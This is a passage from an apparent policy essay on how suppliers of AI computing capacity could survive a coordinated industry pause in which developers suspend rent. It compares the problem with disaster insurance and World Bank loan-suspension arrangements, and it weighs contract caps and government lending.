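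Temporary tenants would be hardest to find if the whole industry slowed down together. If they paid only $200 million a month, the supplier in the example would be short by $3.5 billion over six months. Other suppliers would be short at the same time. Insurers would face claims from many developers at once, whereas CCRIF can spread its risk across many countries because a storm rarely hits all of them in the same year.

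Private contracts could limit this danger by capping the total rent that a supplier's customers could suspend at once. But in the coordinated slowdown that Amodei and others have called for, developers would still owe any rent above the cap. They might even rush to pause before their rivals' suspensions reached it.

A slowdown that large would probably involve governments, which could lend to suppliers while the rent was suspended. Public lenders already do something similar after disasters. The World Bank now offers 45 small states the option to suspend repayments on new and existing loans, and it had arranged its disaster loan to Grenada before the storm. A government that wanted the power to order a pause could also arrange loans in advance, and decide then whether developers or taxpayers would bear the losses if some suppliers failed to repay.
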